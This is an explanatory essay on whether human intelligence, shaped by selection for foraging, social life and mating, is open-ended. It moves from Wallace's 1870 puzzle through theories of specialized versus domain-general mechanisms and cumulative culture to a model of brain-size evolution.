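# Does a mind evolved for foraging and mating have open-ended general intelligence?

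## What the question asks, and where it comes from

For most of their history, human beings lived in small groups by hunting and gathering. During that time, natural selection favored brains that helped them find food, live with others and win mates. Nobody in those groups did calculus or designed an aircraft, yet their descendants do both with much the same kind of brain. Biologists, psychologists and philosophers have argued since the nineteenth century about what this implies. Some take it as a sign that human intelligence has no fixed limit. Others suspect that a mind with this history must be specialized, good at its old tasks and unable to grasp much else.

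### Wallace's puzzle

Alfred Russel Wallace, the naturalist who discovered natural selection independently of Charles Darwin, gave the problem its classic form in *The Limits of Natural Selection as Applied to Man* (1870). He started from the premise that a change spreads only if it benefits the animal that has it, and that selection carries an animal only as far ahead of its rivals as survival requires. If so, no animal should have an organ far better than its way of life demands.

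Wallace then compared brain sizes, using skulls. A gorilla's brain filled about 30 cubic inches, and his averages for living human peoples ranged from 77 to 94, though some came from very few specimens. He put the rough proportions at 10 for apes, 26 for "savages" (the usual Victorian word for foragers and similar peoples) and 32 for Europeans. The forager's brain was therefore much closer in size to the European's than to the ape's. But Wallace ranked foragers only a little above the animals, and far below Europeans, in how they used their brains. He thought foragers hunted with no more forethought than wolves or foxes, while Europeans reasoned their way through law, science and chess. Foragers had brains nearly as large as a philosopher's, although by the rule a brain "a little superior to that of an ape" would have been enough for the life he believed they led.

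Wallace concluded that something had prepared the human brain in advance. Natural selection could not have done this, because it works only on present advantage, but a breeder can select for a future purpose. Wallace compared the brain to the London dray-horse, which natural conditions alone would perhaps never have produced. He inferred that a "superior intelligence" had guided human development for a purpose, and he argued in the same way from naked skin, the skilled hand and the singing voice.

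Wallace created part of this puzzle himself by badly underrating what foragers know and do. He thought, for instance, that their languages had no words for abstract ideas. But the puzzle remains even after correcting him, because a forager's life, however demanding, never required a proof in geometry. The psychologist Steven Pinker (2010), in *The Cognitive Niche*, restates the question in that form and answers that people applied to abstract subjects a kind of reasoning that had evolved for outwitting plants and animals.

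Wallace first sketched the argument in an article of 1869. Darwin had some warning of it, and on 27 March 1869, before reading the article, he wrote to Wallace hoping he had not "murdered too completely your own & my child". After reading it, Darwin replied on 14 April that he differed "grievously" and saw no need for any additional cause in the case of man. Wallace granted in his answer of 18 April that a few years earlier he would have found such opinions just as wild, and in an 1864 paper he had treated human intelligence as something selection could act on. Neither man persuaded the other. Darwin wrote "I groan over Man" on 26 January 1870, and on 27 January 1871, after reading Darwin's chapters on the subject, Wallace wrote that he was still not altogether convinced.

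The American philosopher Chauncey Wright gave a more detailed reply in *Limits of Natural Selection* (1870). Wallace had shown, at most, that a forager's brain can do more than the forager uses it for. Wright argued that this doesn't show the forager has more brain than he needs, because the extra abilities may be by-products of the useful ones. He thought the useful ability was language, and suggested that even the smallest proficiency in it might take more brain power than the greatest proficiency in anything else. If so, every human group needs nearly the whole brain, and abstract reasoning further develops an ability they all already have. Wright also noted that many animals feed by suction, the principle behind the pump, yet nobody infers that something was preparing them for engineering.

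*Man and Natural Selection*, a review from 1871, added that animals that people tame and teach also show more brain power than they habitually use. On that view, some surplus is ordinary, and the human surplus stands out for its size. Wright admitted that nobody could measure how much brain language requires, so his reply defeats Wallace's inference but doesn't establish what did happen.

### Adaptations, by-products and exaptations

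Later biologists gave Wright's distinction standard names. *Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) describes three ingredients of natural selection: individuals vary, offspring inherit some of the variations, and some inherited variations lead to more offspring. Where nuts are the main food, finches with beaks that crack nuts well survive more often and leave more young, so their beak shape becomes more common. Sexual selection is the part of this process that works through competition for mates. For example, some birds' bright plumage attracts mates even though it uses energy and alerts predators.

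An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors survive or reproduce, such as sweat glands, which hold body temperature steady. A *by-product*, or spandrel, is a trait that came along with an adaptation but wasn't useful itself. The whiteness of bones is a by-product of their high calcium content, which presumably spread because it made bones strong.

Gould and Vrba coined the third term in *Exaptation* (1982). An *exaptation* is a trait that evolved for one use, or for none, and later took on another. Their main example is the feather. They borrow an account in which feathers first kept the ancestors of birds warm, larger feathers on the arms then helped them catch insects, and feathers served for flight only after that. The black heron of Africa has added another use, spreading its wings over shallow water and fishing in the shade.

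By-products and exaptations overlap, since a by-product that becomes useful is an exaptation. Darwin had noticed an example in the unfused seams of a young mammal's skull, which ease its passage at birth. Young birds and reptiles have the seams too, though they only have to get out of an egg, so the seams must have arisen for some other reason.

It is often hard to tell whether a mental ability is an adaptation or a side effect. Buss and colleagues explain that an adaptation is identified by signs of design for a particular job, such as complexity, economy and precision, that would be unlikely to arise by chance or as a side effect. Nobody thinks chess passes that test, but language is disputed. Buss and colleagues report that Gould came to count language, along with art, commerce and war, among the side effects of a large brain, whereas Wright thought language was the most likely reason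 to have a large brain.

Those terms concern where a trait came from. Psychologists also ask what range of material a mental mechanism can work on. A *domain-specific* mechanism deals with one kind of problem and responds only to information relevant to it. Easton, Fleischman and colleagues (2010) describe psychological adaptations this way, as circuits that take in "delimited units" of information. A fear of snakes, for example, responds to snakes but doesn't help with arithmetic. A *domain-general* mechanism works on many kinds of material, as trial-and-error learning does when it links an action to whatever reward follows.

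A mechanism can be domain-general without being unlimited. Trial and error, for example, can be applied to almost any puzzle but fails at most of the hard ones. Conversely, a collection of narrow mechanisms may solve a wide range of problems if their outputs can combine.

### The inference, step by step

The modern argument keeps Wallace's observation and drops the guiding intelligence. Something like it is also at work in the dispute between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether human intelligence is general. Spelled out, it runs:

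1. Selection shaped the human brain for foraging, group life and mating.
2. That same brain turned out to be able to do science and mathematics.
3. So what the brain can do does not depend on what selection shaped it for.
4. So either (a) its ability has no fixed limit, or (b) people can improve a brain of this kind without limit.

Step 1 is well supported in outline, though researchers disagree about which selection pressure mattered most. Step 2 is well documented, but people did their science with writing, instruments and one another's help. The achievement belongs to an *assisted mind*, a mind together with its tools, and it is not obvious how much credit the brain deserves.

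The link between the two steps is less secure than either step. In *Did humans evolve to fill a “cognitive niche”?* (2010), on the blog Why Evolution Is True, the biologist Jerry Coyne finds it eminently reasonable that science and mathematics are by-products of reasoning that evolved for other purposes, but he asks for stronger evidence than plausibility. He explains that such evidence is scarce partly because signs of selection in human DNA do not show whether a gene spread by helping people survive or by helping them find mates. The convincing experiment would be to move stretches of DNA between humans and chimpanzees and look for a change in cognition, but that would be unethical.

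Step 3 is the first to go beyond the evidence. Steps 1 and 2 show that the brain's abilities extend past the original tasks, but not that they are independent of those tasks. Feathers have served for warmth, hunting, flight and shade, and every one of these uses depends on a feather being a light, flat covering that an animal can spread. Mathematics might similarly depend on the brain's mechanisms for handling space, objects and quantities, in which case it could extend only as far as those mechanisms can be adapted.

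Step 4(a) goes further, from many abilities to no limit on ability. Gould and Vrba make this leap in passing when they answer Wallace on Darwin's behalf, writing that the brain can work "in an unlimited number of ways" unrelated to the pressures that built it. They may have meant only "very many", which is enough for their actual point that present usefulness is a poor guide to origins. Even a literally unlimited number of ways need not include every way, just as the infinitely many even numbers include no odd ones.

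The first three steps describe what existing brains do, but step 4(b) is a claim about improved brains, which nobody has yet built or bred. It needs a premise about how to get from existing brains to improved ones, and the argument has none.

The opposite inference is that the brain must be limited to particular tasks because selection shaped it for them. This relies on the same rule Wallace started from, that evolution never takes an organ beyond its owner's needs. Wallace saw that the brain does exceed those needs and concluded that selection alone could not have made it. Someone who keeps the rule but is sure that selection did make the brain has to conclude that the excess is illusory or trivial.

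The mistake in both is the rule. Selection explains why a trait spread, but not what else it can do, as the skull seams and the heron's wings show. A weaker version of the thought still holds. Ancestral brains were never selected for understanding quantum theory, so selection gives no assurance that human brains are adequate to it, or to whatever may come after it. That is a reason to expect limits somewhere, but it doesn't show where they are.

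### Three claims, and what would support each

*Open-ended general intelligence* is intelligence with no fixed limit on the problems it can come to solve. People who disagree about whether humans have it are often talking about different things. Three claims in particular need separating, and chess can illustrate all of them.

**Versatility** is the range of tasks that people have learned to do. It includes chess, which people invented, teach to six-year-olds and play extremely well, although no ancestor left more children by mastering it. The evidence for versatility comes from history, ethnography, mental tests, and experiments that compare familiar problems with new ones. All of it concerns tasks that somebody has managed to learn. A doubter can accept this evidence and still reply that people designed chess to suit themselves, with a few visible pieces on a small board, so success at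 it is weak evidence of how well they can handle problems that suit them less.

**Universality in principle** is the ability to learn or compute anything computable, given unlimited time, memory and data. Chess, for example, is finite under rules that force every game to end. A person with endless patience and paper could list every position, then work backwards from the finished games to find the best move in each position. A human being can therefore play perfect chess in principle, though none ever will in practice.

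No list of achievements could establish universality, because any list is finite and the claim covers infinitely many problems. Support has to come from the mathematics of computation, together with a reason to think that humans meet the conditions of its theorems. One condition is unlimited memory, which no brain has, so the claim fits a person using external memory much better than an unaided brain. A single computable task that people provably could not learn, even with unlimited time, memory and data, would refute the claim.

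**Extensibility** is a property of designs, and a design has it if someone can improve the design, by steps they can actually take, until it reaches any given cognitive capacity. One can accept universality and deny extensibility. Even if a patient person could carry out by hand every calculation of the strongest chess program, there might be no workable series of changes that would turn a human brain into one that plays at that strength unaided. The reverse is also possible, because a simple design that is far from universal today might still be improved step by step until it is universal.

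The record of attempts to improve things in stages bears on extensibility. Sometimes improvement continues for a long time, and sometimes it stops at a *local optimum*, a design that every small change makes worse even though a very different design would be better. Even the simplest change to a brain, adding more of it, has drawbacks. Pinker notes that neural tissue uses a lot of energy and that a large head makes birth dangerous. An engineer building a brain would not face the second problem, and so may be able to make improvements that evolution could not.

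## Evolutionary theories of how a foraging mind became versatile

Wright may well have been correct, in his answer to Wallace, that abstract reasoning is a by-product of something useful, but he could not explain how a brain that selection shaped for old problems solves new ones. Since then, some evolutionary psychologists and anthropologists have attributed human versatility to a large collection of specialized mental programs, some to a general ability to reason, and some to the know-how that groups hand down. The limits we should expect on human abilities depend partly on which explanation is right.

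### Two kinds of intelligence

Leda Cosmides, a psychologist, and John Tooby, an anthropologist, helped found evolutionary psychology, which studies the mind as a product of natural selection. In *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence*, they distinguish two things that people call intelligence. A mental program has *dedicated intelligence* when it is well designed for solving a fixed set of problems that recurred during a species' evolution. For example, a desert ant that has wandered far in search of food can walk straight home across ground with almost no landmarks, because it keeps a running sum of the directions and distances it has covered. Human color vision also has dedicated intelligence. It corrects for ordinary changes in daylight, so a banana looks yellow both at noon and at sunset, when it reflects far more red light than yellow. The correction fails under the sodium lamps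 of a parking lot, a kind of light our ancestors never saw, and red, green and blue cars all look muddy brown.

*Improvisational intelligence* is the ability to devise solutions to new problems from facts that hold only locally or for a time. Cosmides and Tooby illustrate it by comparing a bison with a hunter from the !Kung San, a foraging people of southern Africa. The bison chooses its grass using programs that all bison have and that work in much the same way wherever bison live. The hunter shoots arrows tipped with a poison that comes only from the larvae of one local beetle species. Many people live where there is no such beetle, and many don't hunt at all, so selection can't have built a program for making these arrows. The hunter must be using programs for broader categories, such as living things, projectiles and prey, and supplying them with local facts.

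Almost any animal would benefit from this ability, yet by Cosmides and Tooby's count only one lineage in four billion years has evolved it. They give two reasons, the first of which is how selection works. A gene variant spreads through a species only if the trait it produces is useful across most of the species' range and over many generations. The resulting programs can therefore rely only on facts that held that widely and for that long, for example that animals tend to know about what they are looking at. A fact about one beetle in one district is too local and short-lived to shape genes. Worse, a program with this history treats each event as an instance of a recurring category, which seems to leave no room for what is distinctive about the event.

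The second reason is computational. A reasoner with no built-in assumptions can take up any subject, but it has no guide to what it can ignore. With ten options at each step, there are a million possible plans of six steps and a trillion of twelve. This is *combinatorial explosion*, a growth in the number of possibilities that soon makes it impractical to search them all. Logic alone doesn't help. Someone who knows P and "if P then Q" can conclude Q whatever the letters stand for, but the rule doesn't identify which of countless true premises are worth combining. Babies avoid this problem by starting with assumptions. At two and a half months, they expect solid objects not to pass through one another, and show surprise when one appears to. A baby without such expectations would have to consider the possibility that objects behave like drops of mercury.

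Evolved minds therefore seem limited to either "general ineptitude" or "narrow competences", as Cosmides and Tooby put it, but humans don't fit either description.

### Bundled programs and scope syntax

Their solution is that one mind contains many specialized programs. Each new program widens the range of problems the mind can handle without making the existing ones less effective. (William James had argued in 1892 that people behave more flexibly than other animals because they have more instincts, when most writers assumed they had fewer.) The specialized programs also make general rules, such as those of logic, useful by narrowing the possibilities to a manageable number.

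A bundle of programs can also respond to a unique situation without containing a program for it. The same man is a physical object, an animal, somebody's son, a possible mate and a person with beliefs. Each of those categories is ancient, but their combination in a given situation may be new, and it may call for something else new, such as the poisoned arrow.

Relying on local facts creates what Cosmides and Tooby call the scope problem. Knowing that the mushrooms at one camp are edible is useful there, but someone who relied on that fact three miles away could die. A !Kung hunter has to know whether the larvae he uses for arrow poison are toxic all year, how long a poisoned tip stays poisonous, and whether a poison that works on a gazelle also works on a lion. Mistakes also spread because people constantly draw new conclusions from earlier ones, much as one wrong entry in a running total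 makes every later total wrong.

*Scope syntax* is their name for the mental machinery that would keep this under control. They suppose that the simplest minds have no notion of true and false and act on whatever they have stored. The human mind adds tags that mark where, when or for whom a piece of information holds, and it cannot pass the information on without its tag. In the arrow example, the hunter stores "there are beetles suitable for arrow poison" under the tag "at Nyae Nyae", a place in !Kung country. The hunter can combine this with other facts under the same tag, such as the presence of game, and conclude that a hunt there would work. The tag prevents the hunter from using the fact to plan a hunt somewhere else. If the hunter only ever travels within the beetle's range, the mind can drop the tag and store the fact without it. It can also add a tag to an untagged fact when an exception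 turns up.

Tags can mark beliefs as well as places. If Bo believes that his arrows are at camp, but a thief has hidden them by the stream, somebody can use "his arrows are at camp" to predict correctly where Bo will look, but not to fetch the arrows.

The tag with the widest use is "suppose". Cosmides and Tooby imagine an early human hunting a colobus monkey in a tree, one branch of which nearly touches a branch of the next tree. The monkey can escape along the branch if the hunter climbs the trunk, or down the trunk if the hunter comes along the branch. But suppose the next tree's branch were missing. Then a hunter climbing the trunk would trap the monkey. The supposition is false, and the tag keeps it separate from what the hunter knows about the real tree. But the hunter can make it true by breaking the branch first, which turns the chain of reasoning into a plan with its steps already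 in order.

This account describes what improvisational intelligence does better than how it works. Cosmides and Tooby suspect that nobody yet has a full account of how it could evolve, and they admit that it is easier to list cases where people combine knowledge from different domains than to explain how they do it. As suggestive evidence, they note that children begin to distinguish appearance from reality at around age four, and grasp that other people can hold false beliefs at about the same age. A single system of tags that matures at that age would explain both changes.

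Tooby (2015), in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, later stated the idea behind the bundle as a law: any program that makes its owner clever about one thing makes them stupid about others. A program gets its power from assumptions, and assumptions that suit one subject mislead in another. For instance, looking for beliefs and desires helps predict what people will do but is a bad way to think about rocks. Tooby concluded that there is no master algorithm for general intelligence. Adding different programs to the bundle shrinks the range of problems it handles badly, but never eliminates it.

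The essay gives no proof of this. The law resembles the no-free-lunch theorem, but that theorem is about averages over all possible problems. As a claim about the problems that actually come up, the law is closer to a rule of thumb. Tooby aimed it at AI researchers who hoped that general intelligence would appear once they had enough transistors. Since then, large networks that learn by one general method have learned to write software and prove theorems, so the law looks too strong as a forecast. It might still describe how such networks work internally, if training fills them with many specialized programs.

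### The cognitive niche and Pinker's answer to Wallace

Improvisation takes a lot of resources and is prone to error, so it needed a large benefit to spread. Tooby and the anthropologist Irven DeVore suggested in 1987 that the benefit was a new way of surviving, the *cognitive niche*. Pinker explains the idea through the evolutionary arms race between organisms and the animals that eat them. Apart from fruit, nearly everything an animal eats is part of another organism, which is harmed by losing it. Plants evolve poisons, and animals evolve speed or armor. The animals that eat them then evolve better livers or faster legs, and the cycle continues for many generations. People instead get past these defenses by reasoning about causes and by cooperating. They can invent a trap within a lifetime, long before their prey can evolve a defense against it.

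Pinker cites the anthropologist Napoleon Chagnon's account of how the Yanomamö of the Amazon hunt armadillos. The hunters recognize an occupied burrow by a cloud of insects at its mouth. They burn the crust of old termite nests, which produces heavy smoke, and fan it into the burrow. The smoke reveals the other entrances, which they seal with dirt. Then they listen for the animal with their ears to the ground, and dig. Once, after the hunters had dug several holes and missed, a man tied a knot in a vine and pushed it down the burrow, twirling it so that the knot made a noise. The others dug where they heard it, and their next hole reached the armadillo.

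In answer to Wallace, Pinker first argues that foragers needed causal reasoning and that its benefits outweighed its disadvantages. He then explains how a mind that evolved to reason about animals could also do algebra through *metaphorical abstraction*, the reuse of ideas about space and force for abstract subjects.

The evidence starts with ordinary verbs of motion, which people also use for other kinds of change. A messenger "went from Paris to Istanbul", but an inheritance also "went to Fred", although the money may never have left the bank. A traffic light "went from green to red" without moving, and a meeting can go from three o'clock to four. Pinker argues that some of the logic of motion carries over with the verb. If a thing has moved from X to Y, it is at Y now and was not there before. Likewise, if the inheritance has gone to Fred, he owns it now and did not before, and if the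 light has gone to red, it is red now and was not before. The place of an object corresponds to what a scientist would call the value of a variable, such as the owner of the inheritance or the color of the light.

The concept of force carries over from objects to people in the same way. Rose can force a door to open or force Sadie to leave. Both statements imply that the result would not have happened without Rose's action, so both are about causes. Variables and the causes that change them are the basic elements of scientific thinking. So a mind that can reason about space and force, notice when a new subject has the same structure, and combine simple ideas into complex ones already has what it needs to begin thinking scientifically.

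Pinker doubts that these expressions are just dead metaphors learned by rote, partly because children make up their own. One child asked, "Can I have any reading behind the dinner?", using a spatial word where an adult would say "after". Adults do something similar when one event reminds them of another that shares only its abstract structure. For example, a barber who won't cut hair short enough might remind someone of a spouse who won't cook steak long enough. These examples are good evidence that people reuse spatial thinking but weaker evidence that this habit produced science, although Pinker adds that such analogies matter a good deal in discovering and teaching scientific ideas.

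Pinker also concedes that science does not come naturally. In most times and places, people have counted exactly only up to two and called anything more "many". Their untaught physics resembles the medieval theory of impetus more than Newton's, and their untaught biology relies on essences and vital forces. A chemistry student has to learn to think of a substance as tiny objects with connectors instead of as something with an essence. The concession supports the theory, since a by-product should be harder to use than an adaptation. But it also means that science has depended heavily on a few inventors and a lot of teaching. Pinker makes the strong claim, without arguing for it, that everyone can learn what the inventors found.

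### General mechanisms as adaptations to novelty

In *The Evolution of Domain-General Mechanisms in Intelligence and Learning*, the psychologists Chiappe and MacDonald (2003) argue that selection directly favored domain-general mechanisms because these helped our ancestors cope with novelty. They take analogy as a sign of such mechanisms, since it can connect any two subjects, such as lawyers with sharks or crime with disease. This flexibility fits poorly with the view that the mind consists mainly of specialized programs.

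Cosmides and Tooby argued that selection can build programs only for recurring problems. Chiappe and MacDonald reply that change itself was a constant feature of human evolution. Pollen from European sites shows that dense, moist forest and cold, dry steppe replaced each other repeatedly and at irregular intervals over the past million years, and some climate swings took only decades. No particular surprise recurred often enough to shape a specialized program, but an animal that handled surprises well would still have left more descendants.

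They accept that a blank slate would be overwhelmed by possibilities, and they think evolved motives prevent this. A hungry child could do a vast number of things, but hunger gives the child a goal, and its fading shows that something has worked. Hunger leaves the method open, so the child can cry for a parent, copy someone who is eating, repeat what worked yesterday or make a plan. With the goal in place, selection can favor any mechanism that helps to reach it, however general.

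Simple learning in many animals relies on the rule of thumb that causes come shortly before their effects and that the effects follow reliably. A rat will use this rule to learn to press a lever for food, though levers played no part in its evolution. The rule meets the condition that Cosmides and Tooby set, because it held nearly everywhere and in every generation. Some regularities are so broad that a program relying on them will work on almost anything, which weakens the argument that evolved programs must be narrow.

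Reasoning by analogy requires more mental abilities, above all working memory, which holds a few items in mind while a person uses them. Chiappe and MacDonald cite an experiment in which people solved analogies while also producing random numbers. The extra load made them more likely to match things by surface features instead of shared relations.

They make two objections to scope syntax. The first is that a system able to put "suppose" or "Bo believes" in front of any statement is domain-general, which seems right. The second is that intelligence works by removing context, whereas scope tags tie facts more closely to their circumstances. To see that sound spreads the way water waves do, for example, a person has to set aside most of what is peculiar to water. The second objection is less damaging, because a mind can need both general ideas and facts tied to their context. A !Kung hunter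 needs a general idea of poison and also has to remember which beetle it comes from.

Chiappe and MacDonald's own account is weak at the same point. Hunger rules out many goals but few methods, so a hungry hunter still has to think of using the beetles. Chiappe and MacDonald would say that memory, trial and error, and analogy supply the candidate methods. But these need something to work on, such as knowledge of animals and materials, and Cosmides and Tooby would say that specialized programs provide it. The two camps are closer than their polemics suggest. Cosmides and Tooby accept general procedures within a framework of specialized ones, and Chiappe and MacDonald accept specialized programs for language, which children then combine with vision when they learn to read. They still disagree about whether selection favored general procedures for their own sake, and about how much those procedures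 could do alone.

### The cultural niche

Both camps look for the source of versatility mainly inside the individual mind. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) instead attribute it to *cumulative culture*, know-how that builds up over generations beyond what one person could invent. They grant that people are probably better than chimpanzees at planning and causal reasoning, but argue that nobody is clever enough to work out alone how to live in even one human habitat.

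Their main example is the Inuit of the central Arctic, who needed powerful bows for caribou and had only driftwood, horn and antler to make them from. A short bow bends sharply and tends to break. The Inuit made theirs thin from front to back and wide near the center, curved them backward, and lashed a web of sinew along the back, where the strain is greatest. Other peoples glued the sinew on, but glue probably wouldn't have held in the cold and damp. The Inuit also made layered caribou clothing, snow houses, seal-oil lamps and harpoons.

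Sir John Franklin's expedition shows what happens to people without this knowledge. Ice trapped his ships at King William Island in 1846. Animals were so plentiful there that the Inuit name for the island's main harbor means "lots of fat". The crew had a large library, food for three years and the same kind of brain as the local Netsilik Inuit, but they all died. Roald Amundsen spent two winters there in 1903 and 1904, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing, hunt seals and manage dog sleds, and survived.

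The Polar Inuit of northwest Greenland are perhaps a fairer test of human inventiveness than a starving crew. In the 1820s an epidemic killed many of their older and more knowledgeable members, and the group lost the kayak, the fish spear and the bow. The survivors remembered that these things existed and badly needed them, but for some forty years they could not work out how to make them, until migrants from Baffin Island brought the skills back around 1862.

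Cosmides, Tooby and Pinker all accept that people learn from one another. They treat it as a way of spreading the effort of an invention over many people, and Boyd and colleagues argue that this can't be the whole benefit. Suppose that knowing the right technique is worth 10 and that working it out takes effort worth 4, so that a learner nets 6. The first imitators skip that effort and net 10, so imitation spreads. But conditions change, and as more people copy other imitators, more of them end up with outdated techniques. Imitation keeps spreading until imitators are right only 60 percent of the time and also net 6, which is what everyone netted before anyone imitated.

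Copying benefits the whole population only if it also improves what there is to copy. People can work things out for themselves when that is easy and copy when it is hard. They can also start from a decent bow and make it slightly better, which is far easier than designing one from nothing because about half of all small random changes to an imperfect design improve it. And they can copy the most successful people without knowing why their methods work. In Fiji, for example, women all observe the same taboos against eating certain toxic fish while pregnant or nursing, but they give quite different explanations for them.

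The West Greenland kayak keel shows how haphazard the process can be. Hunters could not aim a gun from a kayak because the boat veered off course as soon as they stopped paddling. In 1824 a prominent hunter, Jens Reimer, tried fixing a half-submerged board to the stern to imitate a ship's rudder, but it did not work very well. Younger men who copied him made worse boards and, out of embarrassment, hid them below the waterline, where they turned out to steady the boat. Fifty years of small changes produced the modern keel.

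Even in this story, somebody had to see that a kayak might use what a ship uses, which is the kind of analogy that Pinker, and Chiappe and MacDonald, have in mind. The cultural theory also fits bows better than Wallace's harder cases, because a hunter can copy a good bow without understanding it, but a mathematician who copies a proof without understanding it cannot extend it. Boyd and colleagues agree that flexible thinking matters, but they have shown that it is not enough.

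### Breadth, or no fixed limit?

All of these theories can account for breadth. It is much less clear that any of them yields open-endedness.

Cosmides and Tooby hold that the mind breaks every situation down into evolved categories, and only the combinations are new. They therefore expect improvisation to stall when new elements appear, and they think it does. Combining familiar elements can still produce enormous variety. Pinker estimates that an English speaker has about ten choices at each point in a sentence, which makes 10<sup>20</sup> sentences of twenty words. Two symbols, 0 and 1, are enough to write down any text, but other sets of combinations are infinite and still leave things out, as the even numbers leave out the odd ones. What a set covers depends on its elements and the rules for combining them, and nobody has described the mind's rules in enough detail to tell which case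 it resembles. Pinker's analogies raise the same doubt, because they extend only to subjects that share a structure with space, force or something else people evolved to understand, and it is an open question how many subjects don't.

Chiappe and MacDonald come closer to describing an open-ended individual mind, since they put no restriction on subject matter. Their account does limit how much complexity a mind can handle. People make more errors on analogies as the number of elements and transformations increases, so an unaided mind should fail at problems that are too complicated, even when they are not especially strange. Cosmides and Tooby note that writing eases this limit by letting people build conceptual structures too large to hold in mind at once. A mind with such aids can therefore handle more complicated problems than a brain by itself, though it may still have a limit.

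The cultural niche looks more promising, because no single person has to understand the whole. Morgan and Feldman (2024) go furthest in this direction in *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*. They argue that animal systems also accumulate changes but eventually stop, while human culture does not. A young leafcutter ant queen, for example, starts a new colony with a mouthful of her mother's fungus, and over millions of years the ants' fungus has become genetically distinct from the wild kind. *The transition from animal to human culture* instead treats animal traditions as a dead end that generally does not improve. In ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024), Morgan suggests that nested goals explain the difference between human and animal culture. Making a child's breakfast means getting out the equipment, combining ingredients, cooking and serving,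 each with its own steps in the right order, and people can make such sequences very long.

Morgan says that human culture "never has to stop". The evidence is that it has not stopped yet, but that would also be true if it had a limit it had not reached. Continued growth may depend on circumstances. Polar Inuit culture, for example, went backward for forty years. Winters (2019), in *Escaping optimization traps*, finds that cultural evolution can get stuck at solutions it has already refined, and that it escapes only by exploring new problems fast enough that the problems it is solving keep changing. If so, a culture could be open-ended for a time and later stop being so.

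Tooby is the only one who says much about extensibility. Evolution has tried a tiny fraction of the possible mental programs, and he sees no limit to the new ones people could build, including some that would detect relationships no existing mind can perceive. But each new program has to work with the rest, which requires common formats for exchanging information and rules for which program takes over when they conflict. Tooby learned about such conflicts halfway up a cliff in the Sierra, when his terror of falling interfered with the need to climb to safety. He does not say whether fitting programs together stays manageable as their number grows, and if it doesn't, an endless supply of new ones would be of little use.

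## What human intelligence was selected for: models, fossils and mate-choice studies

The theory of the cognitive niche holds that intelligence evolved for outwitting plants and animals, which would make food its main benefit. Darwin thought that people's ancestors used language and music in courtship, as birds use song, and some researchers now explain much of human intelligence as a way to attract mates. Researchers have tested these explanations indirectly, by building models in which brains evolve, measuring fossil skulls, comparing living primates, and studying whether people today find intelligence attractive.

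### A model of brains and energy

An average woman's brain weighs about 1.3 kilograms, and the human brain is almost six times as large as expected for a placental mammal of our size. Most attempts to explain this look for correlations across species, such as between brain size and group size. A correlation doesn't show whether large groups favored bigger brains or bigger brains made large groups possible. It also doesn't explain why human brains weigh 1.3 kilograms instead of 0.9 or 2. *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution* (González-Forero and Gardner, 2018) addresses both problems with a model that predicts brain and body size in kilograms.

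The model follows a female from birth. Her body consists of brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. At each age she has a limited supply of energy. Some of it maintains her existing tissue and the rest goes into growth, and her genes determine how much growth each tissue gets. The brain uses part of its energy to learn and remember skills, which she uses to obtain more energy. A large brain therefore slows the growth of the rest of the body in childhood but may bring in more energy later.

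Evolution in the model changes the growth schedule. González-Forero and Gardner imagine a population in which everyone has the same schedule, and add a rare mutant with a different one. If the mutant has more offspring over her lifetime, her schedule spreads. They look for a schedule that no mutant can beat, then calculate the adult brain and body sizes it produces.

Where the energy comes from makes a large difference to the result. The model has four kinds of challenge:

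- ecological, in which the female works alone against nature, for instance to find or process food
- cooperative, in which she and a partner of the same age work together against nature
- competition between individuals, in which she tries to get energy at the expense of one peer
- competition between groups, in which she and a partner compete against another pair

Her chance of success is c / (c + d), where c is her competence, which rises with skill, and d is the difficulty of the challenge. When she forages alone, the environment fixes d. The model measures skill as stored information. With the values González-Forero listed in a later paper, a female with two terabytes of skill succeeds at about 74 percent of ecological challenges, and one with four terabytes succeeds at about 91 percent.

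In a contest between two individuals, d is the opponent's competence. Two equally skilled opponents each win half the time, however clever both become. A population that competes in this way can therefore put energy into larger and larger brains without getting any more energy in return. In some versions of the model, this competition produces brains that are too large and bodies that are too small. In others, growing a brain stops being worthwhile, and individuals reproduce early instead. Cooperation also reduces brain size, because someone with a skilled partner can rely on the partner's brain and put less energy into growing her own.

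González-Forero and Gardner searched through the possible mixtures of the four challenges. The best match to modern humans was about 60 percent ecological, 30 percent cooperative, 10 percent competition between groups, and close to zero competition between individuals. With that mixture, the predicted adult brain weighs 1.28 kilograms, and childhood, adolescence and adulthood begin at roughly the right ages.

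In this model, ecological challenges enlarge the brain and social ones shrink it, so these percentages don't measure how much each challenge contributed to the human brain's size. With the same settings, ecological challenges alone produce brains and bodies about the size of Neanderthals', which were larger than those of modern humans. Adding cooperation and group competition reduces both to modern human size.

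In the model, brains also reach modern human size only if young people who already have some skill can still improve their foraging substantially by learning more. If the benefits of learning level off quickly, brains stay at the size of earlier human species. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture may have kept the benefits high, since a child surrounded by knowledgeable people always has something useful left to learn.

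### How much the model can show

Thirteen of the model's parameters come from measurements, including the energy costs of brain tissue. Another nine, such as the energy cost of learning a skill, had no precise estimates. For these, González-Forero and Gardner chose values within a reasonable range that gave realistic human growth when all the challenges were ecological. They then used the same values to test how much social challenges mattered. This favored the ecological hypothesis from the start, and values tuned to a more social way of life might favor a different mixture of challenges. They defend the choice as a reasonable starting point because the main constraint on a large brain is thought to be its energy cost, which they took from data.

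The model also assumes that skill is a single quantity that works equally well on every kind of challenge, so its results can't help decide whether selection built general abilities or a bundle of specialized ones. The modeled population is entirely female, and nobody in it competes for a mate, so the near-zero figure for competition between individuals refers to competition for energy and is not evidence against sexual selection.

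In *Sizing up human brain evolution*, a commentary that accompanied González-Forero and Gardner's paper, the anthropologist Richard McElreath (2018) compares explaining human brain evolution to understanding the design of a racing car. Studying only how engine size varies with the weight and shape of cars would reveal little about why racing cars are built as they are. A model based on physical laws that predicts which combinations of features work best would be more useful. McElreath thinks the great merit of the paper's approach is that it makes precise predictions, so when one fails, researchers can trace the failure to a particular biological assumption.

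McElreath calls ecological challenges the clear winner within the model, but is more cautious about drawing wider conclusions. The model doesn't include cultural change, so the link with culture is speculative. Some of the predicted sizes depend on details such as exactly how skill translates into reproductive success. It is also unclear whether the results apply to how intelligence evolved in other species. McElreath adds that more measurements of how quickly people's skills improve with age would help improve the model.

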